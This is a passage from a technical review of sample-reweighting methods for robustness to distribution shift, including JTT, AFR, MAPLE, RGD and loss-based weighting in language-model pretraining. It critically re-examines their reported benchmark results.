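Both density ratios use a validation set to represent the target distribution. On Gas Sensor, where the model trains on early batches of readings and predicts later ones, cluster weights beat ERM by 1.4 points but the better density ratio by only 0.15. The gain on Scania is 0.6 points, and it stays between 0.6 and 0.8 with each of four ways of generating extra data, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences on the other two datasets are much smaller than the variation between random seeds. Cao and colleagues don't report separate in-distribution scores, so it is unknown whether the weighting lowers accuracy on ordinary data.

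It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from density. Cao and colleagues report that setting γ to 0 in the full method lowers the F1 score on Scania from 0.926 to 0.889. But in their main results, 0.926 is the full method's accuracy and its macro F1 is 0.895, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Setting γ to 0 also keeps the division by n_k, which still favours clusters with few samples. Truck failures are rare, but the paper does not compare the method with plain label balancing. Cao and colleagues tuned the exponents and the number of clusters separately for each dataset, though they used data held out from the training conditions rather than the test set.

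The density penalty can reduce the effective sample size, although Cao and colleagues argue that it increases it. For example, two clusters of 900 and 100 samples, each with the same total weight, have an effective sample size of 360. If a density penalty halves the larger cluster's total weight, the effective sample size falls to about 219. The maximum, 1,000, is reached only when all samples have equal weight.

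The regression results also need checking. On C-MAPSS, the full method's mean squared error is 1.2% lower than ERM's, yet R², the share of variance explained, rises from 0.82 to 0.87. On the same test data, the error would have to fall by about 28% to produce that rise. In a separate set of C-MAPSS runs, the reported errors are about 108 instead of 45.

### Sampling paintings by a detector's score

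*BOOST* (Vijendran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an out-of-distribution detector to choose which paintings a classifier trains on more often. The detector, ODIN, alters each image slightly to make the model more confident, divides the logits by a temperature, and takes the largest softmax probability. BOOST scales this probability by an average for each class, subtracts the result from 1, and samples training images with replacement in proportion to the difference. It therefore samples images more often when the model's confidence is low.

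The temperature T starts at 1 and by default is multiplied by 5 every five epochs, which soon removes most of the emphasis. Suppose a classifier with four classes has logits of (4, 0, 0, 0) for a clear image and (1, 0, 0, 0) for a doubtful one. If we ignore the class scaling and the altered image, the doubtful image is sampled about 10 times as often as the clear one at T = 1, but only 1.24 times as often at T = 5 and 1.03 times at T = 25.

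The main test uses KaoKore, a set of 5,552 faces from Japanese art divided into four classes, and nobles and warriors are the most common. The "dynamic" baselines reselect their training samples during training.

| Sampling | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.33 | 76.13 |
| Dynamic random | 81.49 | 77.70 |
| Stratified by class | 78.17 | 72.93 |
| Dynamic stratified | 75.96 | 74.73 |
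| SMOTE (synthetic samples) | 68.82 | 20.97 |
| BOOST | 84.44 | 79.79 |

BOOST is 7.1 points more accurate than random sampling, but dynamic random sampling, which uses no score, gains 4.2 of those points. The detector, the class scaling and the temperature schedule together add the remaining 3 or so points of accuracy and about 2 points of F1. Vijendran and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs. If the test set held a tenth of the images, an accuracy of 84% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points from the random choice of test images alone.

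The second comparison on KaoKore lists a control model with 79.51% accuracy, which matches neither random baseline. It also swaps BOOST's precision and recall values from the first comparison. In the second comparison, each class's recall differed from the mean across classes by 10.8 points on average, down from 14.6, so performance became more even.

Class balance seems to matter more on PeopleArt, another set of paintings. Vijendran and colleagues resampled it to create different degrees of imbalance. On the original data, BOOST raised accuracy by 1.4 points and F1 by 3.9. On two of the resampled versions, it raised accuracy by 3.0 and 3.6 points but F1 by 16.8 and 13.6. A much larger gain in F1 than in accuracy is typical of a model that has started to predict rare classes more often. They compared BOOST only with random sampling on this dataset, so ordinary class balancing might have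 achieved the same gains.

None of these tests measures robustness to distribution shift. Vijendran and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for images that the model misclassifies, which come from the same dataset as the rest. Their results are evidence about how favouring low-confidence samples early in training affects in-distribution accuracy and differences between classes. They don't show whether a detector can find the training samples that matter for a different test distribution.

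## Does up-weighting misclassified samples help rare groups?

Some methods train a first model and give extra weight to the samples it gets wrong, rather than estimating density. This has greatly raised worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, but researchers usually chose the settings using group labels. Without those labels, the best-known of these methods brings no reliable gain, and balancing the classes often works at least as well.

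### Waterbirds and spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. The Waterbirds dataset contains one by design. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and in the training set 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

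A model that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. ERM models also learn something about the birds, but still rely heavily on the background. In *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), ERM correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land but only 72.6% of waterbirds on land. All four groups appear in the training data, so weights can in principle correct this reliance. If every group had the same total weight, the background would no longer predict the label.

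### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for the rare groups without group labels on the training data:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, so that it learns the easy pattern but doesn't memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect all the training samples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Give every sample in the error set the same multiplier, in practice by repeating it that many times per epoch.
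4. Train a second model on the result.

Liu and colleagues selected 60 epochs for the first model and a multiplier of 100 on Waterbirds, and 2 epochs and a multiplier of 6 on CivilComments. The length of the first stage matters because the model gets too many samples wrong if it trains too briefly and almost none wrong if it trains too long.

The table shows what the multiplier does on Waterbirds. The error-set counts are estimates from the proportions that Liu and colleagues report.

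| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

Before weighting, waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 2% of those with land backgrounds. After weighting, they carry 68% of the weight on water and 56% on land, so the background predicts little about the label. The weighting also reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 to about 355. Liu and colleagues combined these weights with strong L2 regularisation, which also helps keep the weights' effect from fading in long training.

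More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the background correctly predicts the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misses them because waterbirds are the rarer class. These images are still useful, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%, so the mix of groups matters much more than which images are chosen from each group.

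Keeping the error set fixed also helped. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the second model's mistakes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 88.6% with updates every 50.

### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, replace the yes-or-no error set with a graded weight. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it converges. It then computes p̂ᵢ, the probability that the network gives the correct label, for each sample in the other 20%. The weights are

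wᵢ ∝ β_y · exp(−γ · p̂ᵢ)

where β_y is 1 divided by the number of samples in the class, and γ sets how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted samples. At γ = 4.4, a sample with a probability of 0.1 has 34 times the weight of one from the same class with a probability of 0.9. AFR then retrains only the last layer with these weights and penalises moving it far from its original values.

A converged network gives the correct class a high probability on nearly all its training samples, so few training errors remain to identify rare groups. JTT avoids this problem by stopping early, while AFR uses held-out samples, because the network still makes mistakes on new samples from rare groups. On Waterbirds, AFR with γ = 4.4 gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight, even though the held-out part contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. AFR added 6% to ERM's training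 time on average, while JTT tripled it.

The exact weight function made little difference on Waterbirds. After tuning, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% with exponential weights, 89.3% with a focal-style factor, and 89.1% with a power of the inverse probability.

AFR balances the groups less well on CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group. The first model also does poorly on blond women, who outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1, so blond women receive much of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a second network to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. Retraining the last layer with the true group labels reached about 86% accuracy on the worst group, compared with AFR's 82%.

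### The price in average accuracy

The table shows the original results for both methods, along with those of a method from October 2026. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* gives a training sample more weight if its embedding is close to those of rare-group samples in a labelled validation set, and doesn't use errors. Group DRO also uses group labels on the training data. All figures are percentages.

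| Method | Waterbirds: average | Worst group | CelebA: average | Worst group | CivilComments: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 | 92.6 | 57.4 |
| JTT (2021) | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 69.3 |
| AFR (2023) | 94.2 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 82.0 | 89.8 | 68.7 |
| Optimal transport (2026) | 92.7 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 71.0 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 69.9 |

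The Waterbirds averages for ERM, JTT and AFR weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure in-distribution accuracy. Compared with ERM, JTT gained 14 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and lost 4 points in average accuracy. On CelebA, it gained 34 and lost almost 8. AFR lost less average accuracy than JTT on both image datasets but more on CivilComments.

AFR's lead on Waterbirds has held up well, but the 2026 method scores 8 points higher on CelebA's worst group. The 2026 method uses more information, though, because the validation group labels determine its weights as well as its settings.

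Recent comparisons provide less new evidence about the older methods than they appear to, because matching scores in their tables do not show that the older results were replicated. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes its JTT figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from the original paper, and the October 2026 comparison lists AFR scores identical to those from 2023.

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, ran JTT on new data, using five text datasets whose groups include disaster events and reviewed companies. JTT's worst-group score was better than the focal loss's on two datasets and worse on three. The comparison doesn't include a plain ERM model, so it doesn't show whether JTT helped. These datasets also lack a built-in shortcut like the background in Waterbirds.

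### How strong is the baseline?

JTT's gain depends heavily on the ERM model it is compared with. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 62.6% in the October 2026 comparison, 69.1% in the large benchmark by Yang and colleagues, 72.6% in the original JTT paper, and 85.5% in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). These figures span 23 points, which is more than JTT's original gain.

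Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping point that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Their balancing methods draw samples so that each class, or each group, appears equally often in a batch on average. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

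| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| Class balancing | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 |
| Group balancing | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |

JTT clearly beats ERM only on CivilComments, where class balancing does just as well. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to JTT, which has two more settings to tune within the same 50 trials. Its CelebA result also varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 7.7 points). Still, JTT needs two rounds of training, so it should do better than class balancing, which only changes how often each class appears.

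The contents of the error sets help explain why class balancing keeps up. Combining the proportions from Liu and colleagues with the class sizes gives these estimates:

| Dataset | Rarer class | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds | 23% | 72% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | 15% | 86% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 11% | 96% |

On CivilComments, the first model labelled almost every comment as non-toxic, so up-weighting its errors was nearly the same as up-weighting toxic comments. On the image datasets, the error set also identifies rare groups within each class, but much of the extra weight still goes to the rarer class as a whole. AFR's formula includes class balancing, and Qiu and colleagues found that it significantly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds even at γ = 0, where the model's errors don't affect the weights.

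### How much gain remains without group labels?

JTT and AFR compute their weights without group labels, but the results above come from runs that used group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularisation and longer training.

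This change also hurts other methods, so comparing JTT with ERM is more informative. Idrissi and colleagues found that, averaged over four datasets, choosing by average accuracy lowered JTT's result by 19.7 points to 54.4% and ERM's by 15.6 points to 57.9%. JTT thus went from slightly ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind it. Class balancing reached 63.1% when chosen the same way.

Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a model for this purpose. Accuracy on the worst class works better and requires only class labels, not group labels. When Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training on six representative datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, compared with 15.0 points when they used average accuracy. The next table shows their worst-group accuracy when they chose models by worst-class accuracy and had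 no group labels in training or validation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Class weighting | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.3 |
| Class resampling | 70.0 | 74.1 | 61.0 |

JTT scores 2 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds, but 9 points lower on CelebA and 12 lower on CivilComments. Across all 12 datasets in the benchmark, it averages 60.1%, against 59.9% for ERM and 64.3% for class resampling. On one set of chest X-rays, JTT scores 60.4% against ERM's 41.7%, but class resampling reaches 74.3%. Yang and colleagues also searched the settings differently from the original JTT paper, so the missing labels don't explain all of the difference between the two papers' JTT results.

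AFR may depend less on group labels. Qiu and colleagues tested four fixed values of γ with 100 training steps and no penalty on changing the last layer:

| γ | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 72.1 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 61.0 |

ERM scored 72.6% and 47.2%, so most values gave a large improvement. However, the best value differs between the datasets, and some of the gain comes from class balancing.

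Using JTT or AFR blindly is risky, because both do much worse than ERM on some medical data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested them without group labels on GRACE, a registry of heart patients. Worst-group accuracy was 93.3% with ERM, 67.2% with JTT and 52.7% with AFR. AFR's average accuracy also fell, from 95.1% to 58.5%. On intensive-care records, JTT matched ERM's 72.1% and AFR improved on it by 2 points. The paper's JTT scores on the standard benchmarks are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so they don't add independent evidence.

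Results from the paper's own method suggest that errors can still be useful without group labels. The method uses AFR's exponential weights without the class factor and changes the last layer only along a few directions in which poorly predicted samples vary most. With worst-class accuracy as the criterion, it reached worst-group accuracies of 90.1% on Waterbirds, 82.8% on CelebA and 71.6% on CivilComments. A variant that retrained the whole last layer, as AFR does, reached 82.0% on Waterbirds, still 13 points above ERM. The CivilComments results are harder to interpret because the paper reports ERM's worst-group accuracy as 63.2% in one table and 48.0% in another.

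A small number of group labels can restore much of the benefit. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a validation set of 119 images, but only 76.0% with half as many. AFR came close to its best result with five labelled images. Few images therefore need labels, but someone has to know which attribute to label.

Up-weighting can also lower worst-group accuracy when models are selected using only some of the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues selected models for CivilComments using only comments that mention Black people, then tested them on all identity groups. JTT improved worst-group accuracy from 48.0% to 57.8%, but AFR lowered it to 38.1%.

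### Finding most rare samples, or only rare samples?

An error set can miss rare samples or include common ones, and it tends to collect mislabelled ones. Kumar (2026) argues in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, a short report from August, that missing rare samples is the more serious failure. To find rare samples without using group labels at any stage, Kumar trains a network on Waterbirds until it converges, blurs each training image, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. The idea is that the network memorises rare images individually, which makes its predictions on them more fragile.

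The method then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains the network on equal numbers of images from each of the four sets. The table shows each method's test accuracy (%) from a single run.

| Group | Training images flagged | ERM | Balanced by flags | Balanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
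| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%. Kumar reports a loss of one to two points on the common groups, though the table shows a loss of 1.9 points on one and 0.1 on the other. Overall test accuracy rises from 85.8% to 88.9%, but only because rare combinations are much more common in the test set than in training. When the groups are weighted by their training proportions, average accuracy falls from about 97.0% to 96.0%.

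Kumar's ERM baseline of 57.3% is lower than any of those above. The procedure also includes class balancing, but Kumar doesn't compare the full method with class balancing alone. The results come from one dataset and one random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The flags caught 70% of the rare images, but only 37% of the flagged images were rare. Kumar concludes that finding most of the rare samples matters more than flagging only rare ones, since giving extra weight to a common image does little harm. The JTT experiments offer some support. On CelebA, CVaR, which trains on the samples with the highest current losses, picked out blond men slightly more precisely than JTT did but found only 13% of them, compared with 95% for JTT. CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, against JTT's 81.1%.

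Kumar's own results suggest that precision matters too. The flags caught about 70% of the images in both rare groups, but about half of the flagged waterbirds were from the rare group, compared with a third of the flagged landbirds. Waterbirds on land got 82% of the improvement that true group labels would have brought, while landbirds on water got only 27%. Flagged common landbirds take up weight that would otherwise go to the rare ones. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single run and the two groups also differ in size and starting accuracy, but it goes against the claim that false alarms do little harm.

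## Does up-weighting high-loss samples help beyond known groups?

Weighting samples by their individual losses can improve accuracy without predefined groups, but most gains are only one or two points and appear on ordinary data as well as shifted data. This suggests that the methods improve training in general more than they improve robustness to shift. Simply up-weighting hard samples often changes almost nothing. The better results come from methods that cap the weights or learn them from held-out data.

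### Clipped exponential weights on new domains

Kumar and colleagues call their clipped exponential weighting Re-weighted Gradient Descent (RGD). With the loss clipped at 1, every sample whose correct label has a predicted probability below 0.37 gets 1.65 times the weight of a perfectly predicted one, so the method mainly reduces the relative influence of samples that the model already predicts well.

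They tested it on DomainBed, a benchmark where a model trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the remaining one. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, so the test domain didn't influence the choice.

Kumar and colleagues added RGD only to methods that already did better than ERM. FRR encourages a network's outputs to retain information about its features, and SWAD averages a network's parameters over part of training. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unseen domains.

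| Dataset | FRR | FRR with RGD | SWAD | SWAD with RGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.5 ± 0.1 | 88.2 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 78.6 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 1.1 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 ± 0.1 | 69.8 ± 0.2 | 66.3 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 0.3 |
| DomainNet | 45.1 ± 0.1 | 45.8 ± 0.0 | 43.8 ± 0.1 | 44.0 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 69.9 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 68.6 |

RGD helped a simpler variant of FRR more, raising its average from 68.7% to 70.5%. Plain ERM averages 67.6%, 3 points below the best RGD model. The weights can't be credited with that full difference, because they added 0.7 points to FRR and there is no result for ERM with RGD.

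The averages also obscure a large drop in accuracy on one domain. When sketches were the unseen domain in PACS, adding RGD to FRR lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 82.4%, and adding it to the simpler variant lowered it from 83.5% to 81.1%. Accuracy on the other three PACS domains rose in both cases. Up-weighting hard photographs, paintings and cartoons apparently doesn't prepare a model for sketches, which look quite different from all three.

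### Results on ordinary benchmarks

RGD also improved results on tasks without a deliberate distribution shift. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the miniImageNet test measures how well a model learns new classes from one image each. All figures are percentages.

| Task | ERM | RGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT-S network | 78.44 ± 0.35 | 79.11 ± 0.12 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S network | 80.05 | 80.13 |
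| GLUE, average of seven tasks | 80.11 | 82.05 |
| miniImageNet, all tasks | 48.86 ± 0.62 | 51.21 ± 0.63 |
| miniImageNet, worst 10% of tasks | 30.94 ± 0.70 | 33.33 ± 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives the ImageNet gain as 1.01%, but the averages in this comparison differ by only 0.67 points. On GLUE, six tasks improved and one, MRPC, fell by 1.3 points. On miniImageNet, the worst tenth of tasks and the average over all tasks both gained 2.4 points. A method that mainly helped neglected tasks should have raised the worst tenth by more than the average.

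These results fit the theory behind RGD, which corrects for a finite training sample and not for a real distribution shift. The gains on new domains are weak evidence of robustness because they are no larger than those on ordinary benchmarks.

TERM and ABSGD, two similar DRO methods without clipping, scored 78.0% and 77.1% on ImageNet. Both scored below ERM, even though Kumar and colleagues tuned three settings for each. This suggests that clipping is an important part of RGD.

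RGD's result on wrong labels is harder to explain. After Kumar and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, ERM reached 70.8% accuracy and RGD reached 88.9%. Clipping explains why RGD might do less damage than an unclipped method, but not why it beat ERM by 18 points. When mislabelled samples have above-average losses, RGD still gives them at least as much relative weight as ERM does. Another difference in training, such as the learning rate, may be responsible for the gain.

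### MAPLE and weights learned on held-out data

A high training loss shows that a sample is hard, but not whether learning it would help on other data. Some methods address this by learning the weights from a validation set. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents MAPLE, which solves two nested problems. It trains a network on the weighted training samples in the inner problem, and adjusts the weights in the outer problem to reduce a measure of out-of-distribution (OOD) risk on validation data.

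To see how the outer step works, consider a single training step of size η on n samples. If R is the validation risk, its derivative with respect to sample i's weight is

∂R/∂wᵢ = −(η/n) · ∇R · ∇ℓᵢ

MAPLE raises a sample's weight if the sample's gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient, because training on the sample then lowers the validation risk. It can therefore lower the weight of a mislabelled image even if the image has a very high loss. MAPLE uses this one-step derivative to approximate the effect of the whole training run.

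The outer risk can be CVaR, the average loss on the worst samples. Zhou and colleagues used the worst 20% for Waterbirds and CelebA, with these results in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Worst group | CelebA: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| CVaR on the training data | 96.0 | 75.9 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
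| MAPLE | 92.9 | 91.7 | 89.0 | 88.0 |

CVaR appears to be much more useful on held-out data, where a network's errors on rare groups remain visible, than on training data. On CelebA, MAPLE raised the share of weight on blond men from under 1% to about 20%. Average accuracy still fell considerably, by 4.4 points on Waterbirds and 6.6 on CelebA.

Zhou and colleagues do not report variation between runs for these two datasets. Their ERM and Just Train Twice figures match those in the Just Train Twice paper, and they use the same setting, in which only the training set lacks group labels.

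MAPLE takes a lot of compute because every update of the sample weights requires training a new network to convergence. On CelebA, the groups' shares of weight took about 100 updates to reach their final levels. However, the weights can be reused, since those learned with an 18-layer network also worked for a 50-layer one.

Training to convergence also tends to cancel the effect of positive weights. MAPLE partly avoids this with a sparsity constraint, which limits how many samples it keeps and gives the rest a weight of zero.

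Zhou and colleagues argue that MAPLE is less prone to overfitting because it searches over sample weights, which are far fewer than a network's parameters. Their bound on the gap between validation risk and true risk contains the term

M · √(2 ln(2|W|/δ)/n)

where |W| is the number of possible weightings, n is here the number of validation samples, and M measures how much one sample can change the risk. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, but |W| can be enormous. In their experiments on coloured images, validation data made up 10% of the total. If each of the other samples could have just two possible weights, the term would be at least 3.5 for losses between 0 and 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

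### Choosing hard validation samples

Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024), in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, also learn weights from validation data, but they choose which samples to hold out. They reason that the validation set acts as a target, so validating on hard samples should produce weights that help with hard cases.

The simpler version trains an ERM model and computes each sample's margin, the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. The samples with the smallest margins, up to 10% of the data, become the validation set. A second network then learns to weight the remaining samples so that the classifier does well on the validation set. In the full version, called LRWOpt, a third network chooses the split during training. It is trained to select validation samples on which the classifier does badly, while the weighting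 network is trained to improve performance on them.

The comparison includes random and easy validation sets, MAPLE, and a simple baseline that weights each sample by its ERM margin. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first three rows are in-distribution (ID) tests, and the other four involve a distribution shift. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that earlier networks mostly misclassified.

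| Test data | ERM | Margin weights | MAPLE | Easy set | Random set | Hard set | LRWOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.45 | 79.22 | 80.12 | 79.13 | 80.02 | 81.17 | 81.42 |
| ImageNet | 75.65 | 75.23 | 75.35 | 74.17 | 74.88 | 76.26 | 76.61 |
| Retina scans, same source | 90.65 | 90.80 | 91.06 | 89.86 | 91.00 | 91.78 | 91.89 |
| Retina scans, new country | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
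| Camelyon, new hospitals | 70.22 | 70.46 | 70.35 | 70.13 | 70.22 | 71.06 | 71.43 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 71.32 | 71.40 | 71.59 | 72.12 | 71.46 | 72.56 | 72.68 |
| ImageNet-A | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Margin weights, the most direct test of up-weighting hard samples, changed accuracy by less than half a point in every row. Learning the weights isn't enough either, since MAPLE and the random validation set also stay close to ERM on most tests. Choosing hard validation samples makes a visible difference.

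LRWOpt gained 1.0 to 2.0 points on the ID tests and 0.2 to 1.4 on the shifted ones. On retina scans, the gain shrank from 1.2 points on the original source to 0.7 in the new country. As with RGD, the method seems to improve the classifier overall more than it prepares it for shift. The table has no standard deviations, so the smallest differences could be noise. The iWildCam row gives average accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance on rare species.

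Jain and colleagues obtained larger OOD gains by using one part of an OOD dataset for validation and another for testing. With ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.1% on the test renditions and from 75.7% to 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet. With ImageNet-A and a larger network, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 7.9% on the ImageNet-A test images and from 77.3% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet. They summarise these results in the introduction as gains of 1–3% on both kinds of test, but both ID gains are below 1 point.

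This experiment assumes that samples from the target are available. Using them to set the weights worked better than adding them to the ERM training set, which raised accuracy on renditions only to 47.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 74.9%. LRWOpt takes about 1.6 times as long to train as ERM.

Their theorem doesn't explain why hard validation samples should be useful. With unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function, the method solves

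max over S of [min over θ of the loss on S]

where S is any subset containing a fixed fraction of the data. Ordinary DRO has the two steps in the opposite order, so it must find one classifier that works for every S. Here the classifier can adapt to S after S is chosen. If each input determines its label, such a classifier has zero loss on every subset, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. If some labels are ambiguous or wrong, the maximum favours subsets containing them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their margin-based version isn't competitive when label noise is very high.

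### Language models that see most data once

Loss-based weights have also been useful in language-model pretraining. In *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) recompute each sample's weight as training progresses. They tested their methods on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, as well as smaller ones. They report faster convergence and better performance, and the strategies that worked best reduced the influence of redundant or uninformative samples. *DataFlex*, a 2026 framework for training on dynamically selected data, describes the approach as giving larger weights to higher-loss samples.

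Down-weighting low-loss text and up-weighting high-loss text are the same operation once the weights are normalised, but it is easier to see why the method might work if it is described as down-weighting. Large text collections contain many near-copies and stock phrases. If a model has a low loss on a passage it hasn't seen before, it can already predict that passage, so training on similar text is likely to add little.

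When a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, a low loss may only show that it has memorised the sample. Almost every sample eventually has a low loss, so the weights stop being informative and lose much of their effect. In a single pass, by contrast, each loss is measured on new text, and the weights continue to influence the model throughout training.

This lasting influence has a cost. Suppose a sample's weight is exp(s · ℓ), without clipping. Training on fresh samples then minimises the expected value of exp(s · ℓ) instead of the expected loss. Because ℓ = −log p, a fully flexible model doesn't learn the true probabilities π but a flatter version:

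p ∝ π^(1/(1 + s))

If one of two continuations has a true probability of 0.8 and s is 0.5, the model learns a probability of 0.72 for it. Up-weighting high-loss text thus makes the model overestimate the probability of unlikely text, even with unlimited data, though clipping limits this distortion.

High loss also doesn't distinguish rare but useful text from corrupted text. To address this, *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) scores each sample by its self-influence, which measures how much training on the sample changes the model's loss on that same sample. The method emphasises high-scoring samples early in training and reduces their weight later, because high scores often indicate noise. It outperformed training on randomly chosen data on five datasets. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* weights samples by their similarity to trusted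 examples, without using the loss.

Loss is an even less reliable guide when samples come from different domains, because some kinds of text are naturally easier to predict. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives domains with lower loss more weight, in proportion to 1/√loss, and uses running averages to keep the mean weight at 1. In a test on 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general knowledge as mathematics, the ratio of the two domains' weights stayed near 1:2 to 1:3. The final result was competitive with that of a fixed 1:2 ratio, without a separate search for that ratio. This is compatible with the results of Sow and colleagues, because a method can favour easier domains while still favouring harder samples within each one.

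Kumar and colleagues also tested RGD in pretraining, but those results provide little evidence about weighting. For a BERT model, accuracy at predicting hidden words rose from 71.31% to 71.35%, less than the standard deviation of 0.11. For a six-layer model trained on a billion-token dataset, the average loss fell from 2.922 to 2.898. They clipped the loss at 1 in this second test. If the weights applied to whole passages, nearly every passage would have had a loss above 1 and therefore the same weight. They also tuned the learning rate for RGD but used the default for the baseline, which could explain the small gain.

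### Adversarial training as a stricter test

Research on adversarial robustness shows that the apparent benefit of weighting can depend on how the model is tested. An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that the model misclassifies it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that increase the loss while keeping the total change within a limit. Adversarial training trains the model on such altered images.

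*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It estimates this distance by counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction. An image misclassified after one step gets a large weight, and one still classified correctly after every step gets a small weight. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, GAIRAT then normalises the weights to a mean of 1. It keeps all weights equal during an initial period, when the distance estimates would be uninformative.

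In the original experiments, GAIRAT made models more robust to PGD with little change in accuracy on unaltered images. This seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. However, the experiments used PGD both to set the sample weights and as a main test of robustness.

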